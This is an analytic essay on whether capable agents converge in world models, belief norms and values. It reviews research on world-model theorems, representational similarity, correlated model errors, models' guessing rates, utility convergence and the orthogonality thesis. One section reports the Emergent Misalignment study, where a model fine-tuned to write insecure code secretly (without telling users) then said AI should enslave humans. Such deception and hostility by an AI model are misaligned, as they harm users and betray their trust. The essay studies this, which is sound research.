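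In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider agents that must cope with changes to their environment. Suppose rain reaches the river both directly and through a mill pond. Records show that rain and a full pond occur together, but may not show which causes the other. If the miller drains the pond, the keeper has to know that this lowers tonight's flood risk but won't stop the rain. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that makes the best decision under every change in a large class must have learned the causal structure of its environment, meaning which things cause which and how probable each effect is given its causes.

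Their proof shows how to extract this knowledge. You ask the agent what it would do if the miller drained the pond with some probability and filled it otherwise, and you vary that probability until the agent's decision changes. The probabilities at which the decision changes, found for many such mixtures, determine the causal model. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model may miss some weak causal links, and the error in its probabilities grows in proportion to the agent's regret, as long as the regret is small.

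Richens and Everitt assume that the agent knows what has changed, that its decision doesn't affect the relevant part of the environment, and that the best decision depends on what the environment is like. The theorem also has exceptions for finely tuned environments. Most importantly here, it recovers only the causes of whatever the agent's utility depends on. The keeper and the saboteur both care whether the valley floods, so they need the same causal model. An angler who cares only about trout might need a different one.

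Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. A world model is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from each state to each other state. Suppose the keeper wants to know how often a sluice opens when someone turns its wheel. They ask a competent agent to press one of two buttons and then turn the wheel 100 times. If it presses the left button, it succeeds if the sluice opens at most $k$ times. If it presses the right button, it succeeds if the sluice opens more than $k$ times. The agent will press right when $k$ is small and left when $k$ is large. If it switches at about 70, the keeper can tell from its choices alone that the sluice opens about 70% of the time.

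The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the state and doesn't act at random. For every goal with up to $n$ successive steps, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The error in the recovered estimate of a transition probability $P$ is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

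If $P$ is one half and $\delta$ is 0.1, the bound is about 0.24 for 11 steps, 0.075 for 101 and 0.024 for 1,001. Two agents with opposed final goals that were both this competent at 1,001 steps would have to agree to within 0.05 on the probability of that transition. The bound is looser for rare events, relative to their probability. If $P$ is 0.01, the bound for 101 steps is 0.015, which is larger than $P$ itself.

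An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action is an exception. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that acts optimally for all such goals whatever the transition probability is, so that probability can't be inferred from its behaviour. They also note that their theorem shows only that the behaviour of the agents it covers encodes a world model, not that those agents use one to plan.

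The assumption of competence at every goal is very strong. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, but the models recovered from these agents were still accurate on average, and the error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random or can't see the whole state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only low average regret over a set of test goals. If the environment is partly hidden, the agent's memory must distinguish any two histories that the tests treat differently enough. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that aren't told which task they face, and whose knowledge of the world must therefore be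 in their memory of what has happened.

Nayebi also proves something close to convergence. If two agents have almost no regret on the same tests, and neither stores more than the tests require, then they must draw the same distinctions in memory, although they may encode them differently. But no theorem can show that an agent must draw a distinction that its goals never test.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that real competence is always patchy. They prove that, for any fixed fraction of the best possible success rate, a suboptimal agent whose next action depends only on the current state and its goal will fall below that fraction on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore test one transition at a time, comparing the agent's choices with a known probability. For transitions that pass, their bound is much tighter than the earlier theorem's. With 100 steps,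 $\delta$ of 0.01 and a probability of one half, it is about 0.008 instead of 0.071. An agent that passes these tests for the sluice can still be badly wrong about the mill.

A single goal requires little knowledge of the environment. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) assume that an observer starts out knowing nothing about an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions. They prove that learning the optimal policy for any single reward that isn't the same in every state gives the observer exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, although a full description of the environment needs 1,900 independent probabilities. The keeper's policy would provide 46 bits about how to keep the valley dry, and the saboteur's would provide 46 bits about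 how to flood it. An agent with a single final goal may still need many skills, because very different goals often call for the same means, so in practice it could need to know far more than 46 bits.

### What a model can leave out

If a goal tests only some distinctions, an agent with limited memory has a reason to ignore the rest. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise. A planner judges an action by its immediate reward plus the expected value of the state it leads to,

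$$r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

where $v(s')$ is the value of the next state and $\gamma$ discounts the future. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if they always give the same answers to this kind of calculation.

Suppose that when the keeper opens a sluice, the water may run into a meadow, a ditch or the valley. In a simplified model, the water never runs into the meadow. The keeper only wants to keep the valley dry, the saboteur only wants to flood it, and a beekeeper with hives in the meadow is happy only if the water runs into the ditch.

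| Where the water goes | True chance | Simplified model | Value to keeper | Value to saboteur | Value to beekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ditch | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Valley | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected value, true chances | | | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Expected value, simplified model | | | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The simplified model is very wrong about the meadow, but its errors don't harm the keeper. They don't harm the saboteur either, because the saboteur has the opposite goal, and reversing a goal doesn't change which differences matter. The beekeeper can't use the model at all, even though the beekeeper's goal doesn't conflict with the keeper's. Opposed goals may therefore require more similar models than goals that are merely different. Over many steps, a model that works for one agent is guaranteed to work for an agent with the opposite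 goal only if both evaluate the same policies.

Grimm and colleagues prove that as you add policies and value functions, the set of equivalent models shrinks until only the true one remains. With 20 states and 5 actions, a model's transition probabilities can vary in 1,900 independent ways. Requiring the model to give the right answers for 10 independent value functions and 5 independent policies reduces that number to at most 1,000, and using 20 independent value functions with the same policies reduces it to zero. This fits the theorems about world models, in which competence at more goals also forces the model closer to the truth.

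Grimm and colleagues also show that if a learner can represent only a limited set of models, the model that makes the data most probable may not be value equivalent to the truth, even when another model in the set is. In that case, choosing the model that best fits the data leads to worse decisions. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) reports that models chosen for their usefulness can outperform conventional ones with the same capacity. Grimm and colleagues argue that the same principle explains the success of MuZero, DeepMind's program for playing board games and video games.

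This is good evidence that the norm "choose the model that best fits the data" depends on an agent's goals and limits, but weaker evidence that agents with different goals should have different beliefs. We could interpret the keeper's model as not distinguishing between meadows and ditches, with the 0.9 covering either. To bet on where the water would go, the keeper would need a more detailed model, and the evidence would support the same model for both the keeper and the beekeeper.

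### When to answer

Goals can also affect how sure an agent should be before it commits to an answer. In 1877 W. K. Clifford wrote that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe something on insufficient evidence. William James replied in 1896 that inquirers have two aims, "Believe truth! Shun error!", which can conflict. Axtell explains in *Epistemic Value, Duty, and Virtue* that someone who cared only about gaining true beliefs would believe everything anyone told them. Someone who cared only about avoiding false ones would be far more cautious.

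We can put a number on the trade-off. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error costs $c$ points, and withholding an answer scores 0. If your confidence in an answer is $p$, you expect $p - c(1-p)$ points from giving it. This is more than 0 exactly when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

| Penalty for an error | Answer only if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.90 |
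| 99 | 0.99 |

Suppose the saboteur's penalty is 1 and the keeper's is 9. If both are 80% sure that the river will rise, the saboteur will say so and the keeper will withhold judgement. An AI model faces the same trade-off when it decides whether to guess or admit that it doesn't know. If the penalty is less than 1, the threshold falls below one half, and someone who thinks a rise has an even chance could earn points on average by asserting both that the river will rise and that it won't. So people who assign the same probabilities and whose penalties are at least 1 never contradict each other outright, although one may answer when the other stays silent.

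Axtell argues that people with the same evidence can reasonably disagree because there is no single best balance between the two aims. The calculation supports reasonable disagreement about whether to believe a claim outright, but not about its probability, which both agents put at 0.8 before considering the penalties.

Philosophers of science call a related problem inductive risk. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgements, because evidence never proves a hypothesis and they must decide how much evidence is enough to accept it. In his example, we rightly demand stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective, because a mistake about the drug would be much worse. Similarly, if failing to open the sluices before a flood is 19 times as bad as opening them unnecessarily, the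 keeper should open them whenever the chance of a flood is above 5%.

Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Rudner had anticipated this, and answered that reporting a probability means accepting a claim about what the probability is. Heather Douglas gave a stronger answer in 2000, when she pointed out that scientists make risky choices long before they reach a conclusion. In studies of whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer in rats, experts who looked at the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Someone more afraid of missing a poison might reasonably count the doubtful slides as showing tumours.

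Jeffrey's reply seems right for an ideal Bayesian with unlimited time, who could keep a probability for every doubtful slide. Anyone who must record either "tumour" or "no tumour" can't do this. Suppose that whenever the gauge is hard to read, the keeper records a rise and the saboteur records no rise. They then have different data, so the merging theorems no longer guarantee that their forecasts will converge.

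### Choosing what to look at

Everyone who reads the river gauge sees the same digit, but agents often have to act to get data, and their goals can affect which data they collect. Suppose a north sluice opens 90% of the time and a south sluice 60%, but nobody knows these rates. The keeper tries each twice. The north sluice opens both times and the south one jams both times, so the keeper uses the north sluice from then on. The saboteur, who wants a sluice that jams, keeps testing the south one.

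The saboteur has seen the south sluice open 60 times in 100 tries, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of 61/102, or about 0.60, that it will open next time. The keeper has seen it fail twice in two tries, so the rule gives 1/4. Both have conditioned correctly from the same prior, but their estimates may never converge, because the keeper has little reason to try the south sluice again. Good's theorem doesn't give the keeper a reason, since it assumes that testing has no downside, and a test might leave the sluice jammed on a wet night. The two would agree at once if the saboteur published their notes, but a saboteur would have good reason not to.

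An agent that follows its goals when it looks for evidence must also ignore a great deal. The philosopher Jane Friedman argued in 2020 that this puts the norms of inquiry in tension with the usual norms of belief. While the keeper is counting cracks in the dam, the evidence also supports countless beliefs about the clouds and the ducks. The usual norms permit the keeper to form them all, and perhaps require it, but forming them would spoil the count. *An instrumentalist unification of zetetic and epistemic reasons* tries to resolve the tension by deriving both kinds of norm from one principle, that a reason to pursue an end is also a reason to take the means to it. ("Zetetic" means to do with inquiry.)

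### Wanting to believe

In all these cases, the agent wants something that depends on the world, but an agent may also want to hold a particular belief. Suppose the keeper sleeps well only when at least 90% sure that the dam is sound, and is now 95% sure. If the keeper could do nothing about a faulty dam tonight, an inspection would bring no benefit and a 5% chance of a bad night, so the keeper will avoid it. Good's theorem doesn't apply here, because learning the result could itself make the keeper worse off. The keeper's wish to feel sure changes only what evidence the keeper gathers, and a crack the keeper happened to see would still be evidence of a fault.

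Sometimes a belief affects whether it is true. A climber might succeed at a dangerous leap 60% of the time when unsure of making it and 80% of the time when certain. The better chance of survival is a reason to be certain, even though certainty overstates the odds. In *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, Thomas Kelly (not the Kevin Kelly who defends Ockham's razor) asks whether such benefits can make a belief rational, and examines the ways people might try to control what they believe.

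People can't usually believe something just because believing it would be useful. A machine that could edit its own memory might be able to, and this is the clearest case in which a goal could change an agent's credence while its evidence stayed the same. But this would be risky. A climber who made himself certain of success would also see no point in carrying a rope, so an agent that edited one belief would have to stop it from affecting the rest. An agent that wants many things from the world therefore has a strong reason not to edit its beliefs this way.

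### Are epistemic reasons instrumental?

If accurate beliefs are useful to almost everyone, perhaps their usefulness is the whole reason for following the evidence. Willoughby's *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism* defends this view, epistemic instrumentalism, on which norms such as "respect your evidence" get their force from helping you achieve valuable ends. W. V. Quine expressed a similar idea early on when he called normative epistemology "a branch of engineering" (quoted in Brössel, Eder and Huber, *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality*, 2013).

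Thomas Kelly objected in 2003 that we have reasons to believe many things we have no interest in. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), a set of seminar notes, lists some of his examples, including whether Bertrand Russell was right-handed and whether the American politician Hubert Humphrey was an only child. Knowing the answers would have served none of Kelly's goals. He even wanted not to know how a film he hadn't seen ended, yet if someone had told him, he would have had excellent reason to believe it.

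One reply is that beliefs by their nature aim at truth, so anyone who has a belief on a subject also aims to get it right. Kelly answers that the aim of a heart is to pump blood, but it doesn't follow that everyone with a heart has that aim. Another reply is that we can judge a belief by how well it serves the goal of truth, whether or not the believer has that goal. That seems a good way of judging beliefs, but Kelly points out that we are then no longer judging them as means to the believer's own ends.

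Willoughby (2023), in *Against Universal Epistemic Instrumentalism*, examines attempts to show that following the evidence is useful in every possible case. Mark Schroeder's version relies on the fact that any piece of information might turn out to matter, as when a radio quiz asks about the ending of a film. Willoughby objects that ignoring the evidence might also turn out to be useful, yet we don't treat that chance as a reason to ignore it. Something other than small chances would have to explain the difference, and the small chances would then be unnecessary. Adam Leite's version recommends following the evidence as a general policy. Willoughby replies that if the policy is useful in a given case, we don't need to appeal to policies, and if it isn't, the reason to follow it in that case isn't instrumental.

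Willoughby remains an instrumentalist, and thinks that true cases of indifference are much rarer than philosophers suppose. A person who refuses to believe a colleague about a film risks giving offence and looking odd. To remove every such reason for belief, we have to imagine someone with very few goals or in a strange situation. This is a fair point about people, but less reassuring about the paperclip maximiser, which has only one final goal, although most facts about metallurgy would still be useful to it.

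Cowie (2014), in *In defence of instrumentalism about epistemic normativity*, argues instead that if our reasons to believe in line with the evidence have nothing to do with usefulness, it is an embarrassing coincidence that doing so is also generally useful. Kelly's supporters could reply that evidence tends to lead to true beliefs, and true beliefs tend to be useful. That explains why following the evidence is usually useful, but not why we would still have a reason to follow it when it isn't.

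Willoughby imagines beings whose only goal is to flout the norms of belief. An instrumentalist has to say that these beings have no reason to respect their evidence, while Kelly can say that they are irrational. But calling them irrational wouldn't change how they reason. To predict how unfamiliar agents will reason, we need to know how far good reasoning would help them get what they want, and both sides can agree about that.

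## Do present AI systems converge in what they believe, how they infer and what they value?

Present AI systems show what some capable learners come to share, but they are a poor sample of all possible learners. Most are neural networks of a few similar designs, and their developers train them on overlapping parts of the internet and sell them for similar purposes. Two models may agree because they learned about the same world, or because their data, designs or developers' choices were similar. Only the first kind of agreement gives us much reason to expect an unfamiliar learner to agree too.

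### Which things are near which

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and computes its answer from that list. Inputs that the network treats as similar get similar lists. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, their representations approach a single statistical model of reality, even if the networks learn from different kinds of data.

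We can't compare two networks' lists of numbers directly, because the lists may have different lengths and the numbers have no common meaning. Huh and colleagues instead compared which items each network represents similarly. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found its neighbours, the 10 other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with a language model. The score is the average fraction of neighbours that the picture and its caption share. It is 1 if the models always pick the same neighbours, and about 0.01 if their picks are unrelated.

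Language models that were better at predicting text had representations more similar to those of vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks also resembled each other more. But the highest similarity score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16, which means they shared fewer than two of ten nearest neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

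They suggest that convergence happens because every new task rules out some representations, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks favour simple solutions. They also prove a result about an idealised world. Suppose a learner only has to tell whether two observations come from nearby moments. In the best representation, the similarity between observations $a$ and $b$ is, up to a constant,

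$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability of their occurring close together. If floods and sirens each occur 1% of the time, and occur together 0.5% of the time, the ratio inside the logarithm is 50. Now suppose every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events produce the same ones. The ratios are then the same for pictures as for sentences, so a learner that only sees and a learner that only reads arrive at the same similarities. Real pictures and sentences don't match up so neatly. It is hard to see, for example, how a picture could convey a belief in freedom of speech.

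Later studies have narrowed the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. Measures that use all the similarities between inputs at once, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), give higher scores to networks that represent each input with a longer list of numbers, even when the lists are unrelated. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions many times and measuring how far the true pairing's score exceeded the shuffled scores. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score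 stayed near 0.85.

Models' representations increasingly match in which items are near each other, but not in how far apart those items are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that this match extends beyond close neighbours. The study linked all the items in each representation into one network, keeping the total length of the links as short as possible. The networks of more capable models had more links in common, but this trend flattened as the comparison required the lengths of the links to match too.

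A more damaging objection is that 1,024 pictures are too few. In such a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be some other vehicle, because there is nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*. At that size, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model. The score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, although pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between vision and language held up only when they counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours. The two kinds of model agree on broad categories but arrange things within them differently.

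Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer align better with vision models as their reasoning scores rise. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, trace this partly to poor captions. With careful captions written by people, they found a correlation of 0.66 between alignment and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was still 0.59 after a language model shortened the captions to a tenth of their length. But they too compared 10 neighbours among 1,024 items, so their result supports only the coarse kind of agreement.

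### World, data or architecture?

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested whether networks develop more similar representations when they share training data or tasks. In one set of experiments, they varied how much training data pairs of small networks shared. Pairs that shared more data generally had more similar representations. In another set, both networks saw the same images, each with a coloured shape and a digit, but learned different labels, such as the shape for one network and the digit for the other. The more the labels had in common, the more similar the representations became.

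Two learners can therefore see the same things and represent them differently because their tasks differ, just as the keeper and the beekeeper needed different models of the sluice. Sharing both data and tasks had the strongest effect. All these networks were small, and each pair had the same architecture, so we can't infer from the experiments how much each cause contributes to the similarity of today's large models.

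It is also uncertain how much of the similarity between models comes from their architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, and concludes that much of the similarity comes from a shared architecture. But Gröger and colleagues found that some similarity measures, including CKA, can be high for unrelated representations. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) used a different measure and found almost no similarity between untrained networks.

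The same paper concedes that nobody can make the training data of today's large models completely independent. Comparing vision models with language models reduces the overlap, since one kind learns from pixels and the other from words, but both kinds of data still reflect people's choices about what to photograph and what to write about.

Networks can also behave alike without representing things alike. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, but with different training histories. In one experiment, their average accuracies were 98.73% and 98.69%, but their representations still differed measurably. In a longer run of the main experiment, the difference persisted after 50,000 training steps. This fits the earlier point that learners who succeed in the same world need to agree only in their predictions.

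To separate the causes, researchers could build several simulated worlds with different laws, record each world with different instruments so that no two networks share any data, and train several architectures in each world. If the world matters most, networks trained in the same world should resemble each other in fine detail, whatever their architecture, and networks trained in different worlds should not. No one could do this with the whole internet, but it should be feasible on a small scale.

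### A built-in preference for simple functions

Networks might draw similar inferences even if they represent things differently. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. The network saw the right answers for 64 of the 128 possible input combinations and had to predict the rest. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that a learner that picks at random among the functions that fit those answers does no better than chance on the other 64.

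Networks can do better because they start out biased toward simple functions. Training begins from random internal settings called weights. Mingard and colleagues drew random weights 100 million times and recorded which function the untrained network computed each time. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. The researchers measured a function's complexity by how much a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs, and other measures gave similar results.

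The strength of this preference matters a great deal because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. If there are about $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$, each with a probability proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$, then their total probability is proportional to $2^{(1-\alpha)K}$.

| $\alpha$ | Total probability of functions with $K=100$, relative to those with $K=20$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | Equal |
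| 0.9 | 256 times as high |
| 0.5 | About a trillion times as high |
| 0 (no preference) | About $10^{24}$ times as high |

In ordinary networks, $\alpha$ seems to be close to 1, so each level of complexity starts out with roughly the same total probability. Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference for simple functions in one type of network by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. The altered network still made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but it predicted much worse than the ordinary network when the true function was simple. Both networks did poorly when the true function was very complex. Performance on two standard image datasets also fell as the range widened.

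The experiment is strong evidence about why networks succeed, because it changed their bias toward simplicity and left the data alone. It also shows that networks need not have this bias, since widening one range weakens it. A network needs the bias to do well on simple functions, which seem to be common in the world. Developers keep the designs that work, so today's models may share the bias because people selected them all in the same world.

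The experiment compared versions of one kind of learner, so it doesn't show whether a very different learner could succeed with a different bias. In a better test, researchers would search widely for learning methods and keep those that do well on natural data, regardless of how they work. They could then check whether these methods generalise alike on artificial problems that weren't used to select them.

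### Training data as a prior

Language models get much of their inductive bias from their data. If each training sequence comes from a source drawn at random, the predictor with the lowest expected log loss is the Bayesian mixture over those sources, with their probabilities of being drawn as its prior (Li and Teng, 2026, *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*). *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) describes training networks on the output of randomly generated programs to try to approximate Solomonoff's universal mixture. The results suggested that networks can learn general prediction strategies this way.

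A developer can therefore give a network a prior by choosing its training data. Two companies that train on much the same internet text give their models much the same prior, so we should expect the models to make similar inferences even if other priors would have worked as well.

Real training only approximates the ideal mixture, and Li and Teng bounded the resulting error. If a network's expected log loss exceeds the ideal by $\eta$ bits, its extra prediction error, averaged over all the sources, is at most proportional to $\eta$. But on a single source with weight $w$, the extra error can be as large as a constant times $\eta/w$. Suppose an opening occurs in one training sequence in a million. A network could treat the 10,000 digits after that opening as coin tosses, and its expected loss would rise by no more than 0.01 bits. Two networks with almost identical test scores could therefore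 make very different predictions in rare situations.

Ebtekar and colleagues think there is evidence that the most advanced AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. If they are right, each system does so from its own information vantage point, and systems whose developers collect the same text have similar vantage points. Researchers could train systems on two deliberately different mixtures of sources, then test them on sequences rare in both, to measure how much they still agree without a shared prior.

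### Shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another, and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. This suggests that models don't agree only because they find the truth. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them. The models' accuracy and shared characteristics explained between 34% and 62% of the variation in how often two models chose the same wrong answer.

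*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These shared errors make voting less useful. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Suppose there are three wrong options, and anyone who gets the question wrong has an 80% chance of choosing the most tempting one and a 10% chance of choosing each of the others. Two such people will choose the same wrong option with probability

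$$0.8^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.66,$$

even if they have nothing else in common. If the options were equally tempting, the figure would be one third.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using other models' errors to estimate how likely models are to pick each option. This is a sensible way to find pairs of models that are unusually alike, but it can't explain why all the models fail together, because they may all pick the same option only because they were trained on the same misleading web pages.

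*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared some confident errors on 46 difficult science questions, but the sample was too small to establish much.

Planting errors in the training text would be more informative. Researchers could write two collections of text that are identical except for some invented falsehoods about obscure subjects, and train two architectures on each. Errors caused by a planted falsehood would appear in both models trained on the collection containing it and in neither of the others. Errors that all four models made on unrelated questions would need another explanation, such as a question that invites a wrong answer or something the collections have in common.

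### When models guess

Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess when they don't know a fact. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a question set called AA-Omniscience. The firm takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and counts how many the model guessed at. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (Artificial Analysis, November 2026), and the others come from "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..." (Artificial Analysis, October 2026).

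| Model | Developer | Guessed when it could not answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

These models are all highly capable, so high capability has not led them to a single norm about when to answer. As with the keeper and the saboteur, how sure a model should be before answering depends on the penalty for a mistake. The percentages don't show each model's threshold, though, because an overconfident model guesses more often than a cautious one with the same threshold. Some of the models were also tested at different effort settings.

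The developers' choices seem the most likely explanation, since training sets the penalty for a wrong answer. One could test this by training copies of one model with different penalties for errors. If the copies guessed at different rates but assigned the same probabilities to the possible answers, they would have the same beliefs and differ only in their norm for stating them.

### Do their values grow alike?

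*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that language models' preferences also become more similar as the models improve. The method is to ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers, repeat this for many pairs, and fit a utility function to the answers. Because a model may answer inconsistently, each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

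$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average utilities differ by 1 and each variance is 1/2, the model chooses $x$ about 84% of the time.

In larger models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. The utilities of different models also became more similar as their MMLU scores rose, which the paper calls "utility convergence".

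A forced choice between two outcomes produces an answer even when the model has no stable preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that survey-style measures of models' cultural values were highly sensitive to small changes in how the questions were presented. These problems make it risky to treat the fitted utilities as a model's ultimate aims. But unstable answers don't by themselves explain why better models would agree more, since random answers should not converge.

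Similar training could also explain the convergence. All these models learn from text in which people say what they like and dislike, and their developers then train them to give answers that people approve of. A more capable model will predict more accurately which outcome people would call better. If models use that knowledge to answer questions about their own preferences, they could seem to have acquired the same values when they have only learned the same facts about people.

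Further training can change a model's conduct with little data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained, or fine-tuned, OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The same kind of training did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

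The 6,000 coding examples probably changed little of what the model knew about the world, although the experiment didn't measure that. So models with nearly the same knowledge can probably behave very differently, which is evidence against the idea that similar training on facts fixes how a model behaves. The behavior also spread from code to other subjects, which suggests that the model's dispositions are connected. The connections may come from human writing, in which people who deceive others in one way often mean harm in other ways too.

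Both results should be followed up with models that learn the same facts but read about different values. Researchers could write a large body of text about an invented society whose members want very different things from us, keep the science and geography accurate, and train a series of increasingly capable models on it, without later training them to give approved answers. If utility convergence comes from human text, the more capable models should have preferences closer to the invented society's. If their preferences were instead closer to those of today's models, neither the values in the text nor the developers' later training could easily explain it.

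## Does agreement about facts force agreement about values?

Today's language models may prefer similar things only because they learned from similar text. The claim that knowledge itself makes agents want the same things is much stronger. If it were true, a dam keeper and a saboteur who agreed about every fact would also have to agree about whether the valley should flood. According to the orthogonality thesis, neither knowledge nor intelligence has this effect.

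### Any goal with any beliefs

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Knowing an agent's position on one axis doesn't tell you its position on the other, just as knowing how far north a town is doesn't tell you how far east it is. By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could be excellent at all of these and want only to count the grains of sand on one beach.

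The usual argument for the thesis goes back to Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. In modern terms, an agent revises its probabilities by conditioning, which does not depend on its utilities. We can therefore combine any probability function with any utility function. Suppose the keeper and the saboteur both put the chance of a flood at 10% with the sluices open and 60% with them shut. If a dry valley is worth 1 to the keeper and a flooded one 0, opening the sluices has an expected utility of 0.9 for the keeper and shutting them 0.4. For the saboteur, who has the opposite utilities, the figures are 0.1 and 0.6. Because they agree on the probabilities but have opposite utilities, the keeper opens the sluices and the saboteur shuts them.

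Bostrom's orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate action. Bostrom points out that even if some beliefs can motivate people on their own, a strong enough standing desire could override them, or a very intelligent agent might never acquire those beliefs.

The orthogonality thesis has exceptions. *General purpose intelligence* calls it false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. For example, an agent that wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. A very simple system may also have no room for a complicated goal. Bostrom describes cases where an intelligent agent would deliberately change its own final goals. It might come to value keeping promises for its own sake, so that others could verify this and trust it. Facts about other agents can therefore lead an agent to change its values, but it does so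 to serve the goals it already has.

### The strong form

Bostrom claims only that such agents are possible, which leaves open whether some combinations of intelligence and goals are much harder to build than others. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, adds a stronger claim, that pursuing a goal involves no difficulty beyond working out what would achieve it. An agent that wants the number of apples on a table to be both even and odd will do badly however it is built, because no such number exists, while making paperclips is a much easier goal.

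Suppose aliens credibly offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would have no special trouble working out how many paperclips a plan would produce, or searching for a plan that produced more. Neither task depends on why anyone wants paperclips. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could plan at least as well as we could. The strong form of the orthogonality thesis would be false if, for example, such an agent needed a blind spot to keep it from noticing how pointless paperclips are, and that blind spot made it worse at planning.

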